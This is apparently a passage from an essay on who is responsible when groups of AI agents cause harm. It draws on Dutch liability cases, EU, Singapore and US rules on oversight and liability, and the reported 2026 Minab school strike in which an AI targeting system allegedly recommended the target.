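Two Dutch court cases illustrate how responsibility can depend on how easily each party can correct a problem. Cyclists may ride two abreast but not three. In 1948, the Supreme Court ruled that when a third cyclist joins two others, all three are fully responsible, because each can easily put things right. On the river Merwede, up to three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth joined them, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because it was much harder for the others to move.

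The main attraction of full responsibility for everyone is that nobody can wait for someone else to act. Suppose four companies each supplied one of the hospital's agents and each had to pay a quarter of any claim. The $20,000 safeguard would save each company only $10,000, so none of them would buy it alone. A company that expected to pay the whole claim would. (The patient would still receive the money only once, but blame does not have to be divided like a bill.)

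One could object that it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have prevented. Floridi accepts that some cases are tragic in this way. In the others, he argues, everyone knows the rule beforehand, and it is meant to prevent harm rather than to punish. He also admits that careful members may end up compensating for reckless ones, and that challenging a bad policy is riskier for a young employee than for a successful executive.

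Knowing the rule helps only people who can see the danger. A cyclist can see the other two, but the supplier of Checker B may be unable to know how the drafting agent handles changes. The ruling on the boats therefore seems the better model for most groups of agents. It puts responsibility on whoever can most easily correct the problem. In order 71, that is whoever runs the software that stores the approvals.

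### Rules on oversight and liability

Current rules combine parts of these answers. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirement for human oversight. Longo notes that the Act classes AI for emergency dispatch and emergency patient triage as high-risk and requires humans to oversee it. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

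These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and the later one is for AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws. The Act does not cover systems that are exclusively for military purposes.

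Article 14 refers to "the" AI system, so it covers a group of agents only if someone treats the group as one system. If a single company supplied a whole team of triage agents, it would have to make the team's combined behaviour understandable and provide one stop button for the whole team. If four companies supplied one agent each, all four could meet the requirement without anyone checking how the agents behave together. Separate stop buttons could even be dangerous if stopping one agent left another's work half-finished. The hospital might legally become the provider of the combined system, but it would be safer for regulators to say so explicitly. Article 14 also does not determine who is to blame or who has to pay.

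Singapore's government released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit agents' powers from the outset, make people meaningfully accountable for the agents, use technical controls and help users meet their own responsibilities. It also recommends allocating responsibilities clearly within an organisation and between it and its suppliers. This resembles Longo's division by role and Thompson's advice to name the responsible people in advance. But the framework is voluntary, so it gives an injured patient no new right to compensation.

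American proposals focus more on who pays for harm. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems much as they can over other products. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Neither proposal has become law.

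Making developers liable is simple when all the agents run on one company's model, and that company may be better able to pay than a small clinic. But the way a customer sets up the agents can also contribute to the harm. In order 71, the drafting agent's mistake may have come from the model, but the outdated approval counted because of how the hospital had connected its agents. If only the developer had to pay, the hospital would have less reason to fix those connections.

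### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Many people and at least one AI system reportedly contributed to the decision, so the case is a serious test of the four answers. It does not involve a swarm, however, and there is no public evidence that a group of autonomous agents chose the target.

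The inquiry into the Iran school strike began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

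Much of the rest comes from unnamed officials or second-hand reports. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, recommended the school site as a target. It adds that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the unreleased review, which lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is partisan, and its headline overstates this account by naming only AI among the several causes.

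The role of AI in the strike remains in dispute. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in it. President Trump publicly blamed Iran.

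A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the Minab strike if a person approved the target. But Sparrow's worry about people who make the final decision while relying on AI does apply. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites a Ukrainian drone developer who sees a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike. To address this danger, a ban would have to cover targeting recommendations that nobody checks against independent evidence.

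If a person approved the strike, they helped to cause it, but whether they are to blame depends on what they saw and how long they had to review it. Newsweek reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people work on targets in parallel, so that average is not how long anyone had to review the school, but the pace makes careful checks harder. An officer who saw only an outdated entry for a military site would be in a moral crumple zone. If press reports of ignored warnings are right, anyone who received one has more to answer for.

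Command responsibility could apply to the human chain of command, but only if someone in it committed a crime. An honest mistake about the target, even a careless one, would generally not be a war crime under the Rome Statute. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so a trial there is unlikely.

Holding the organisation responsible fits the reported causes best. Old images, too few staff and too much trust in software are failures of the US military as an institution, and it had the information and authority to correct them. It could explain the strike and compensate the families now, without waiting to establish who was to blame. But that should not shield individuals from blame. Thompson would want to know who reduced the staff that protected civilians, who was responsible for updating the target list, and whether either had reason to expect such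 a mistake.

Floridi's approach would begin with everyone whose actions contributed: analysts, officers, the officials who made the cuts, Palantir and perhaps Anthropic. Palantir would have to show that its software was not involved, rather than rely on a lack of evidence against it. That would encourage suppliers to keep better records of how customers use their systems. But it would be unfair as long as the Pentagon holds most of the evidence, because a company several steps away cannot clear itself without it. With so many people under suspicion, the most senior might also avoid attention more easily.

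Publishing the findings would let the families learn who approved the target and what those people knew at the time, though it would not settle who is to blame. Sparrow considers that information the least that anyone owes them.
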